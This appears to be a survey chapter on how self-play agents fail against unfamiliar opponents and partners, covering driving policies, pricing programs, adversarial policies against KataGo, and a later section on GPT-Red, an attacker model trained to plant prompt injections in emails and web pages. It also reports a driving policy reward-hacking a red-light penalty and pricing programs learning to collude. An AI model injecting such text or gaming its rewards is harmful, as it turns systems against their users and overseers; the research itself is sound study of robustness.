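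The first premise matters even if the rewards still sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and whenever one differs from the other two, that player loses two points and the others gain one each. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If two of the players are then replaced by opponents who always show heads, the remaining player, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point per round. This happens even if the new opponents never agreed to play the same way.

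The second premise does not hold for driving. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by pure self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. On 10,000 new traffic scenes, it collided in 1.0% of runs when copies drove all the cars and in 2.7% when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. The scenes came from the same dataset, so the co-players were the main difference. Some of the extra collisions were unavoidable, because a replayed car follows its recorded path even if something is in the way. But the policy was at fault in 2.1% of runs, about twice its total collision rate among copies.

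### Learning from a perfect opponent

The third premise is difficult to check in most games because nobody knows what perfect play is. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses a family of games in which a short formula gives perfect play. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered from 0 to $K$ and wins if any piece reaches level $K$. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

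A piece on level $l$ is worth $2^{-(K-l)}$, which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. A perfect defender always destroys the set that is worth more, and wins whenever the pieces are worth less than 1 in total.

For example, let $K=3$, with one piece on level 2, worth 1/2, and three on level 0, worth 1/8 each. The total is 7/8, so the defender can win. If the attacker puts the high piece in one set and the three low ones in the other, the defender must destroy the high piece, which would otherwise reach the top on that turn.

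Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that played optimally, which means dividing the pieces as evenly as possible. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that made lopsided divisions, and the defenders did considerably worse, even though this attacker is weaker in theory. The optimal attacker never makes lopsided divisions, so the defenders never lost reward in training for handling them badly. When the researchers looked for simple rules that trained defenders had learned, they found that some defenders valued a set with one piece below an empty set.

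On average over eight runs, a defender that trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the lopsided attacker, a hand-written strategy it had never met. With 15 levels, the learning attacker lost games from positions that a perfect attacker would have won. These mistakes may have helped the defender, because a badly chosen division gives it practice with uneven sets. This explanation fits the way the game works, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

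The same games show what happens when the fourth premise fails. Defenders trained with many levels did worse when tested with fewer, and the bigger the change, the worse they did. The perfect strategy is the same for any number of levels, so a defender that had learned it would have done just as well with fewer.

### Strategies that self-play never taught

In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed Running With Scissors, a grid version of rock-paper-scissors, to test agents against unfamiliar opponents. Two players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each sees only a small area around itself. When one tags the other, the game compares their collections. A player whose opponent has mostly rocks should have mostly papers, and it earns more if papers make up a larger share of its collection. A good player therefore scouts first, because the items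 missing from the grid show what the opponent has picked up.

The researchers trained 12 specialists as held-out opponents. Each received bonuses for collecting one of three kinds of item, with four specialists for each kind. The agents under test never met these specialists in training and instead learned in groups of six agents with the same design but different random starting points.

Agents of two standard designs, trained through self-play, scored barely above zero against the specialists, about what a random player would get. Agents of the same designs learned to beat the specialists when they trained directly against them. The networks were evidently capable of the right responses, so the first agents failed because of what they had learned in self-play.

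In a tournament of 120 trained agents, these agents lost on average to the researchers' own OPRE agents, so they were not playing an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy might also only break even here, because the value of the game is zero, but it would not lose on average.

OPRE estimates what the opponent is doing and picks from 16 learned responses. It uses what the opponents saw during training, but plays without that information. Against specialists, OPRE agents trained by self-play won most of the games that an OPRE agent trained directly against them would win, but they earned fewer points. A player holding one rock, two papers and one pair of scissors earns about 33 points against an opponent holding six rocks, one paper and one pair of scissors. With five papers instead of two, the player earns about 62. The self-play agents collected cautiously, which makes sense against strong opponents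 like themselves but earns fewer points against a specialist.

A variant of OPRE did better than OPRE against the opponents it had trained against, but worse against unfamiliar ones. A designer who chose between the two by their training scores would have picked the wrong one for playing new opponents.

### Collusion with a stranger

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by punishing a rival that undercuts them. Eschenbaum and colleagues tested whether this collusion survives a change of rival. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a similar simulated market, then matched each program with one it hadn't trained with. Their collusion index is the share of a perfect cartel's extra profit that the programs earned, with 0 meaning ordinary competition.

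The programs' level of collusion was between 0.70 and 0.87 in training. When a program faced a new rival trained in an identical market, the level fell to about zero and stayed there for as long as the programs' policies were fixed. The new rival had also learned to collude, so the fall was not caused by pairing a colluding program with a competitive one.

The programs had learned different ways of punishing a price cut. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but return to it in different ways after a disturbance. A program's way of returning worked with its old partner because the two had learned it together. A new partner responded differently to the same prices, and the two ended up at different prices, often lower ones.

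In a second test, the new rival also had different costs, so both the co-player and the regime changed. The index fell by 72% on average, less than when only the rival changed. Where the index stayed high, the seller with the lower costs was making most of the extra profit, which doesn't look much like successful collusion. The smaller fall therefore doesn't show that the bigger change was easier to handle.

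This failure to generalise is bad for the firms but gives their customers lower prices. The lower prices may not last, because programs that kept learning with the new rival returned to a fairly high level of collusion, though this took a long time. The original training took more than 2 million rounds on average, and few firms could afford that many rounds of experimental pricing in a real market.

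Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a quicker way to make high prices last, which was to let each program observe only its own previous price. The programs then could not learn responses tailored to one partner. This produced high prices in only some markets, but those prices barely changed when a new rival arrived. However, a rival could deliberately undercut such a program without retaliation, because the program cannot observe the rival's price. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate how they design their pricing programs.

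### Driving among strangers

The strongest evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for others it did not train with comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. Copies of the policy controlled all the moving cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, with up to 150 vehicles in one world.

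The copies behaved differently because each had its own random weights on the parts of its reward, such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each copy could observe its own weights but not its neighbours', so it had to allow for any of them driving recklessly.

The researchers then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks with no further training. It beat the best earlier system on each one, including systems built for that benchmark. On Waymax, which uses recorded street scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the policy was at fault in five, which it could have avoided.

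The paper reports an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but this is weak evidence of how the policy would drive among unfamiliar drivers. The figure comes from a simulation in which copies of the policy drove all the vehicles, with settings that made every one of them prioritise safety. The benchmarks are better evidence, but their traffic was simple. Fixed rules controlled most of the other cars, and in Waymax the cars followed the paths of recorded human drivers. No human reacted to what the policy did. The CARLA benchmark also differed less from training than the other two did, because Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own.

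A later attempt at the same approach did much worse. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two models about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. On one set of CARLA routes, the models scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The researchers watched recordings of the failures, which had several causes:

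| What the car did | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car, and neither gave way | New co-player: the policy relied on others to cooperate |
| Stopped halfway through a tight turn that it had room to finish | New regime: unfamiliar road shapes |
| Avoided a red light by driving round the stop line in the oncoming lane | Reward hacking: the penalty covered only the line |
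| Drove past a stop sign when no other car was near | Missing reward: training had no penalty for this |

Differences in scoring rules also caused problems. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the models and estimated that in about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had already crossed the line. CARLA counts this as an offence, but their simulator did not.

This study doesn't cleanly test Gigaflow's claims, because its models were smaller and were trained on different roads, with either 57 or 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap in scores. The study does show that a poor benchmark score can result from failures that need different fixes. More varied traffic might help with the overtaking, but it would not fix the loophole in the red-light penalty.

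### From games to mathematics

SPIRAL involves a bigger shift between training and test tasks. Liu and colleagues trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

Playing the games may have taught the model habits that are useful in mathematics. Liu and colleagues found examples of it working through cases one by one and calculating expected values in its written reasoning. But a copy of the model that only imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, so more than half of the improvement was possible without self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, so the larger gains may come partly from learning to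 lay out and finish an answer.

Liu and colleagues also report that training against a fixed opponent failed because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. Self-play avoided this by constantly changing the opponent. But the benchmarks have no co-players, so a higher score in mathematics doesn't show that the model can deal with an unfamiliar opponent.

### What the successes have in common

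Most of the successes involved highly varied training. Gigaflow varied the rewards, vehicles and maps, and *TerraZero* (2026) attributes its robustness to the combination of self-play and this randomisation. In the attacker-defender games, the better defender trained against an attacker that kept changing.

Sisask and colleagues give the most direct evidence that variety in training matters. They randomly changed how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10%, without including the changes in the policy's inputs. Models trained without these changes made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently.

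Variety helps because it makes rare situations common enough to learn from. In the earlier example, suppose the designer makes the agent's weak line come up in 20% of training games instead of 1%. Learning to win 60% of those games then raises the overall win rate by 10 points instead of half a point. Similarly, Gigaflow's reckless drivers make red-light running common enough to learn from, when it would be rare if every copy had a sensible reward.

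Self-play also creates some variety by itself, since agents that are still learning make mistakes and have to recover from them. Recordings of good drivers contain few such moments. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car started near the edge of the road. The policy trained by self-play slowed down and steered back into its lane, while a policy trained to imitate human drivers drifted off the road.

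Some results suggest that more variety is not always better. In Running With Scissors, six differently initialised agents were not varied enough to prepare one another for the specialists. In SPIRAL, adding two more games to poker raised the average score by only 1.1 points. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that perturbations, data augmentation or both slightly lowered the average score of a self-play driving policy, from 93.1 to between 92.2 and 92.4. It also found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car in mixed simulated traffic, although the self-play policies received twice as many updates. Other sources of varied traffic may therefore work as well as copies of the agent.

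The designer's choice of what to vary also matters. Sisask and colleagues trained their cars among reckless drivers and with unreliable steering, but only on the streets of Tartu, and tight turns elsewhere still stopped them. Random variety is also unlikely to reproduce an opponent trained specifically to find the agent's weaknesses.

If the designer knows what will change, the agent can train for it directly. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes NOMAD, a method that prepares a driving policy for a new city through further self-play on that city's map. It needs no recordings of local drivers, so the policy still has to learn how to behave in traffic by driving among copies of itself.

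## Opponents trained to find a weakness

The most direct way to find out how badly an agent can lose is to train an opponent to beat it. Littman did this in 1994 by freezing his grid-game agent and training a challenger against it. Researchers now call such a challenger an adversarial policy. It learns to beat one fixed victim using only legal moves, and it doesn't have to play well against other opponents.

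Freezing the victim makes the attacker's task much easier, because the attacker can use standard single-agent reinforcement learning against an opponent that doesn't change. The attacker only needs to play against the victim, and doesn't need to see inside its network. Real attackers often face a fixed victim too, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

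### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated robots that kick penalties, wrestle and block each other's way. Another group had trained these robots by self-play against random past versions of themselves, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and its reward depended only on whether it won.

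In one game, a two-legged runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, which had trained with the runner, won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

The runner might have failed simply because it had never seen such an opponent. But a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all were also unfamiliar, and each won less than 1% of its games. To find out whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, the researchers replaced its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value:

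| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

As expected, the runner did worse when it could not see an ordinary blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversarial one, so the attack must have worked through the runner's observations. Neither blocker is better overall, since the table shows that each does better against one of the runners.

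The result also shows that the runner and the ordinary blocker were not in equilibrium. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, no other blocker could have won more than 47% against that runner. A trained attacker gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more.

The attack worked better against some victims than others. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the arena instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls only 15 of the numbers that the victim observes, instead of 24. A four-legged body is probably also harder to topple, so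 the comparison does not isolate that cause.

The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell to around 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner that met both blockers in this extra training forgot less, although the ordinary blocker still won roughly ten percentage points more often than before. New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. The extra training had stopped the runners from falling over at the sight of their opponent, but the new attackers lay in their path and tripped them.

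### A Go attacker that loses to beginners

The robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. KataGo, the open-source Go program, is a better test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a version trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Without looking ahead, its network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. KataGo normally searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

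Unlike a self-play program, the attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker's search also differed from that of a self-play program, which predicts its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker used KataGo's network instead, so it searched for moves that work against KataGo's replies, even if they would be poor against better replies. This requires a copy of KataGo that can be run on any position, but not access to its weights. To save computing time, the attacker normally predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, because simulating KataGo's search in full would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

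An attacker with random starting weights would lose every game against the full KataGo program and might never learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against an early version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they switched its opponent to a later version or one that searched more. Like KataGo, the attacker also learned to predict who would own each point of the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

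A better Go player would also beat KataGo, so a win alone does not show that an attacker has found a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the attackers against weaker players and found that they could not beat them. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both of the attackers described below. The stronger one also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, which forms a cycle at the top of the game, where Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to be rare. The attacker was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their replies as though they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it much.

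### Did the pass attack only exploit the scoring?

The first attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The attacker secured one corner of the board and left a few hopeless stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, although it could still have captured those stones. The attacker passed too, ending the game, and won on points.

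Human Go players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily by that custom, but these games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, which left the dead stones on the board. An empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither player under these rules, so KataGo received no points for most of what it controlled.

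Wang and colleagues respond to the natural objection that KataGo was following human custom and lost on a technicality. They say that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and that the network receives the rules as an input. KataGo had also trained under many sets of rules, and the set used in these games was at least as common as any other. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up between a few percent and 20% of the training games.

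The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules in force, but not that it misjudges Go as people play it. As with box surfing in hide-and-seek, the answer depends on whether the program that decides the winner applies the rules the designer has in mind. A professional who uses KataGo to analyse human games has little reason to worry about this attack.

The weakness was also easy to remove. Letting KataGo search with only eight visits per move cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, though the rate rose back to 88% when the attacker simulated that search in full. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as before and won all 1,000 games against this attacker.

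### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has nothing to do with passing. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will want to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
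3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it. It plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
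|---|---|---|
| None, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last figure rests on 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. Still, more search clearly helps KataGo, though it is not a practical defense because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker had also learned to set its traps further in advance when its victims searched more. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with a million visits. They gave it a billion visits for each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

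This attacker cost far more to train than the first, 2,223 GPU-days or about 14% of KataGo's total.

The objection about scoring does not apply here, because the captured stones leave the board during play and the loss is just as large under human rules. One of the researchers, a Go expert, confirmed this by learning the strategy from the attacker's games and using it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on a public server against the strongest program available there, under normal human conditions. He also won after giving that program nine free moves at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

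People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited this weakness before. Self-play had missed it too, probably because both sides had the same weakness. If KataGo evaluates an endangered ring as safe, neither copy tends to play towards capturing one, so the situation rarely arises and neither side learns from it.

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another strong program, without having trained against either. The rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

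### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the new networks, after which it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

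Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence along with two others. They report each attacker's training compute as a percentage of the victim's. Anyone with as much compute as the victim's developer used could train an equally good program and win half its games against the victim, so an attack is efficient only if it succeeds with much less than 100% of the victim's training compute.

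| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
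| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

#### Practising the dangerous positions

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, and their share of its self-play games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. It still lost to an attacker that built a slightly different kind of ring. It also lost to a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life.

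The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which made bigger, longer rings and beat the May 2024 network. They tested no later version, so their figures don't describe newer networks.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker in turn. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim beat all the attackers it had trained against.

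The attacker then trained once more and won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits, so a designer who had tested the victim only on the earlier attackers would have wrongly called it robust. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never met the victims from the earlier rounds. Trained with less than 5% of the victim's compute, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave real protection when the victim could search, but did not remove the weakness.

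The hardened version also lost more often than it won against the original KataGo, which had no defence but won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limits how many rounds of attack and defence can be run.

All the attackers in the series used rings, which differed slightly in size or in the shape of the group inside. People hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against every variant by capturing the inner group in time. The victim, however, had to learn each variant almost from scratch.

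#### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails when the group forms a large ring. A transformer might avoid the problem because it can relate any point on the board directly to any other.

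Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, using nearly the same self-play training method. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. An adapted version of the original attacker won 78% of its games against the program when the program used 65,536 visits. The unadapted attacker, which had trained only against a convolutional network, still won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits.

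The attacker used against the transformer took almost five times as much compute to train in total as its victim, mostly because the victim had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the existing attacker took about 73% of the victim's compute. The experiment tests what causes the weakness rather than how much compute it takes to exploit it.

The transformer's failure rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Self-play could still be a cause, since the transformer also learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent that only ever plays an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may learn a rule for judging whether a group is safe that works in its own games but fails on groups that form a ring.

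Nobody has proved this. A direct test would check whether an equally strong Go program that learned in some other way avoids the mistake. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might also avoid it. A lack of practice cannot fully explain the mistake, because KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after it had practised on many old ones. The networks also seem to generalise poorly from the examples they get. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population methods such as PSRO might find these attacks during training and remove them, but they did not test this.

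### Taking moves away

The attackers described so far could only take actions available to any opponent. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the attacker instead changes the environment by removing some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses, much as a broken motor or a withdrawn software service would. The attacker always leaves at least one action.

The main tests used versions of Leduc poker, where a player has three actions. The victim first trained by self-play with all of them. Then the attacker learned which actions to remove in which situations, while the victim kept training under the restrictions. The victim's average result per hand was:

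| Game | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 6 cards | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| Leduc, 40 cards | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Learned removal did more than twice as much damage as random removal in the small game and almost five times as much in the large one. Even when both affected the same number of situations in the small game, the victim lost 2.32 per hand under learned removal and 1.03 under random removal. Against an attacker that could not see its private card, the victim still lost 1.71 per hand.

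Kujur explains the difference with an approximate formula for the damage from one situation $h$:

$$\text{damage}\approx\rho(h)\times\bigl[Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a_f)\bigr]$$

Here $\rho(h)$ is how often the situation arises, $Q(h,a^*)$ is the expected result of the victim's best action, and $Q(h,a_f)$ is the expected result of the action it is forced to take instead. If a situation arises in 20% of hands and the forced action is 2 points worse, the victim loses about 0.4 points per hand. A learned attacker concentrates on situations that are common and in which the forced action is much worse, while a random attacker wastes most of its removals.

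The same pattern appeared outside poker. In a small chase game on a grid, the fleeing player's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 when actions were removed at random, and to −0.58 when the choice of which action to remove was learned. Always removing the "up" action had no effect, because the player found another route.

The attacker changes the rules, so even a perfect player would lose something, and these losses therefore do not measure exploitability. In one of the tests, the victim did not recover with more training, which suggests that much of the damage came from the missing options rather than from a flaw in what the victim had learned. The study is a preprint by one author and covers only small games.

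### An attacker for language models

An attacker that can change anything will always win, so a useful test must restrict it to what a real attacker could do. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a language model under such restrictions to attack other language models. Its main task was prompt injection, which means placing text in something the target model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make that model act against its user's or developer's instructions.

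A training round has these steps:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model and one place that the attacker may edit, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, tries out drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the restrictions, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The defender carries on with its task and encounters the attack.
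5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes its original task. Training then updates both.

The checks in step 3 guard against reward hacking, because an attacker could otherwise succeed by editing things that no outsider can reach. The defender's reward must also include its original task, because a model that ignored everything it read would resist every attack but be useless.

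The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. It faced a range of defenders, including earlier OpenAI models. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. With nine frozen defenders, it learned to adapt, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others.

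Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. It became better against the defender it trained with and worse against others, as the Go attackers did. Such an attacker was good enough for Wang and colleagues, who wanted to beat only one victim, but OpenAI wanted one that would also work on models it had not built yet.

#### Learning attackers and frozen ones

A smaller controlled experiment compared three attackers as training partners for a defender. Two were frozen language models instructed to attack, one of which could also test its drafts on the defender. The third learned along with the defender. The defender trained with the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

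This supports training the attacker, but it doesn't show that the two sides must learn at the same time, because neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack. A closer comparison would use a strong attacker that was trained beforehand and then frozen.

#### Results on held-out tests

The attacker, GPT-Red, did well outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the victim, it succeeded more often than the human competitors or GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On ten held-out data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but failed on harder ones that GPT-Red solved. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three goals the researchers set for its attack on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

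OpenAI then included attacks from GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6, a later model, and held some back:

- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks, and the researchers tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and an entire type of work, programming with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.
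- When GPT-Red made new attacks in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

The human attacks are the easiest of these tests to pass, because people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. KataGo's later networks also resisted old attacks almost perfectly. The 4% figure is more informative, since GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

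In Go, the defences failed when a new attacker trained against the finished victim. The equivalent test here would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it alone. Without that test, the 4% figure measures how well GPT-5.6 resists one attacker with a familiar style, and is weak evidence about the worst case. All the results also come from OpenAI, which makes both models.

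## Unfamiliar partners and private conventions

An agent can also fail with an unfamiliar partner that is trying to help it. Partners that train together often settle on a convention, a rule that works only because both follow it, such as keeping left on the road. They score highly together, but either may fail with a partner that follows a different rule. The reward is correct in these cases, and nobody is attacking the agent. The colluding pricing programs had the same problem when they faced new rivals.

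### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for each of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 rather than the one worth 0.9, and the random starting point of training determines which of the nine. Partners from the same run always match and score 1. Partners from separate runs match about one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. A player who realises that a stranger can't single out one of nine identical levers will choose the 0.9 lever instead. Two players who both do this score 0.9 every time.

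Suppose that $n$ training runs each produce a pair of policies, $\pi_k^1$ and $\pi_k^2$, and that $J$ is a pair's expected return. The method then has two scores:

$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}J(\pi_k^1,\pi_k^2)\qquad\text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}J(\pi_k^1,\pi_l^2)$$

The self-play score averages over partners from the same run, and the cross-play score averages over partners from different runs. In the lever game, ordinary self-play training scores 1 in self-play and 0.11 in cross-play, while a method that always chooses the odd lever scores 0.9 in both.

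Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first game, without having practiced together or agreed on a strategy. Hu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the designers may agree in advance on a training method but not on what the agents should do. Their example is self-driving cars from several firms that meet on the same roads.

### Relabelling the partner

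Their own method, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine identical levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Where self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J\bigl(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ is a randomly chosen symmetry, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, each player sees its own relabelled version of the game in every training episode. A player who always pulls "lever 3" therefore has a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine. If both players choose the odd lever with probability $q$ and one of the others the rest of the time, their expected reward is

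$$0.9\,q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $q=0$ and 0.9 at $q=1$, so the best policy is to choose the odd lever every time. In the experiment, other-play agents did so and scored as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But several incompatible policies can be equally good under other-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two players choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one of these rules into the other, so other-play doesn't favor either. After a match in the first round, an agent that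 learned to repeat will always choose a different lever from a partner that learned to switch.

### Hints in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. The team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends after three lost lives.

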